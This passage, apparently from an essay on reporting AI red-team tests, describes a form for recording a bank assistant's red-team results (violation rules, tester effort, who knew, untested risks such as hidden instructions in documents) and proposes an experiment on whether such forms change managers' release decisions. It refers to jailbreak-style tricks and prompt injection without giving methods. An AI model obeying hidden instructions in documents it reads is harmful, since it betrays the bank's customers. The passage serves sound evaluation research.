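| Rule for a violation | The reply gives usable help with forgery, encourages self-harm or insults the customer. Two reviewers must agree. | A violation means a security breach, or any wrong answer. |
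| Effort | Four testers for ten working days. They sent each prompt once, and two tricks produced all six violations. | The assistant has six separate weaknesses, or a persistent attacker would succeed only 0.3% of the time. |
| Who was told | The developers knew the dates but had not seen the prompts. The security team knew about the test. | The developers had prepared for these prompts, or the test measured whether staff would notice an attack. |
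| What was not tested | Hidden instructions in documents, differences between groups, the servers, and languages other than English. | The assistant is fair and can resist prompt injection. |
| Who acts on the findings | The assistant's product manager, by 30 April, with a retest in May. | Someone has already repaired the faults. |

The same form would work for the other three reports with small changes. For the bias test, the entry under simulated adversary would be "none". The test has no individual violations, so the bank would instead record how large a gap in approval rates would require an explanation. For the covert exercise, the most important entry would be who was told about it.

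The field for what was not tested is the hardest to fill in, because a team can't list a risk it hasn't thought of. If none of the four teams had thought of hidden instructions, the director could have read all four forms and still missed the problem. The bank could make this less likely by having one person write a shared list of threats and asking each team to mark the ones it had tested. Any threat that no team marked would then be easy to see.

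### Do clearer descriptions change decisions?

There is good evidence that reports leave out important details, and some evidence that those details affect the results. There is much less evidence that including them changes what readers do. Feffer and colleagues left evaluating their question bank to later research. The 2026 experiment examined one question from the bank, but measured how instructions affect attacks, not how readers interpret reports.

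Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts on AI evaluation, who said that policymakers have limited time and technical knowledge and often read evaluation reports only "at a high level". The main users of the reports were other evaluators. A one-page form might suit policymakers better than a long report, but they might still look only at its title and headline number.

An experiment could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers could give two groups of managers the same results from the bank, with only "red team" titles for one group and completed forms for the other. They would ask both groups whether anyone had tested for hidden instructions in documents, and whether the bank should release the assistant. With about 100 managers in each group, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 60% got the first question wrong without the forms and 40% with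 them.

A third group could receive specific titles, such as "bias test", but no forms, which would show how much of the benefit came from the name. The answers about whether to release the assistant would matter most, because a manager might understand that nobody had tested the uploads and still approve the assistant.
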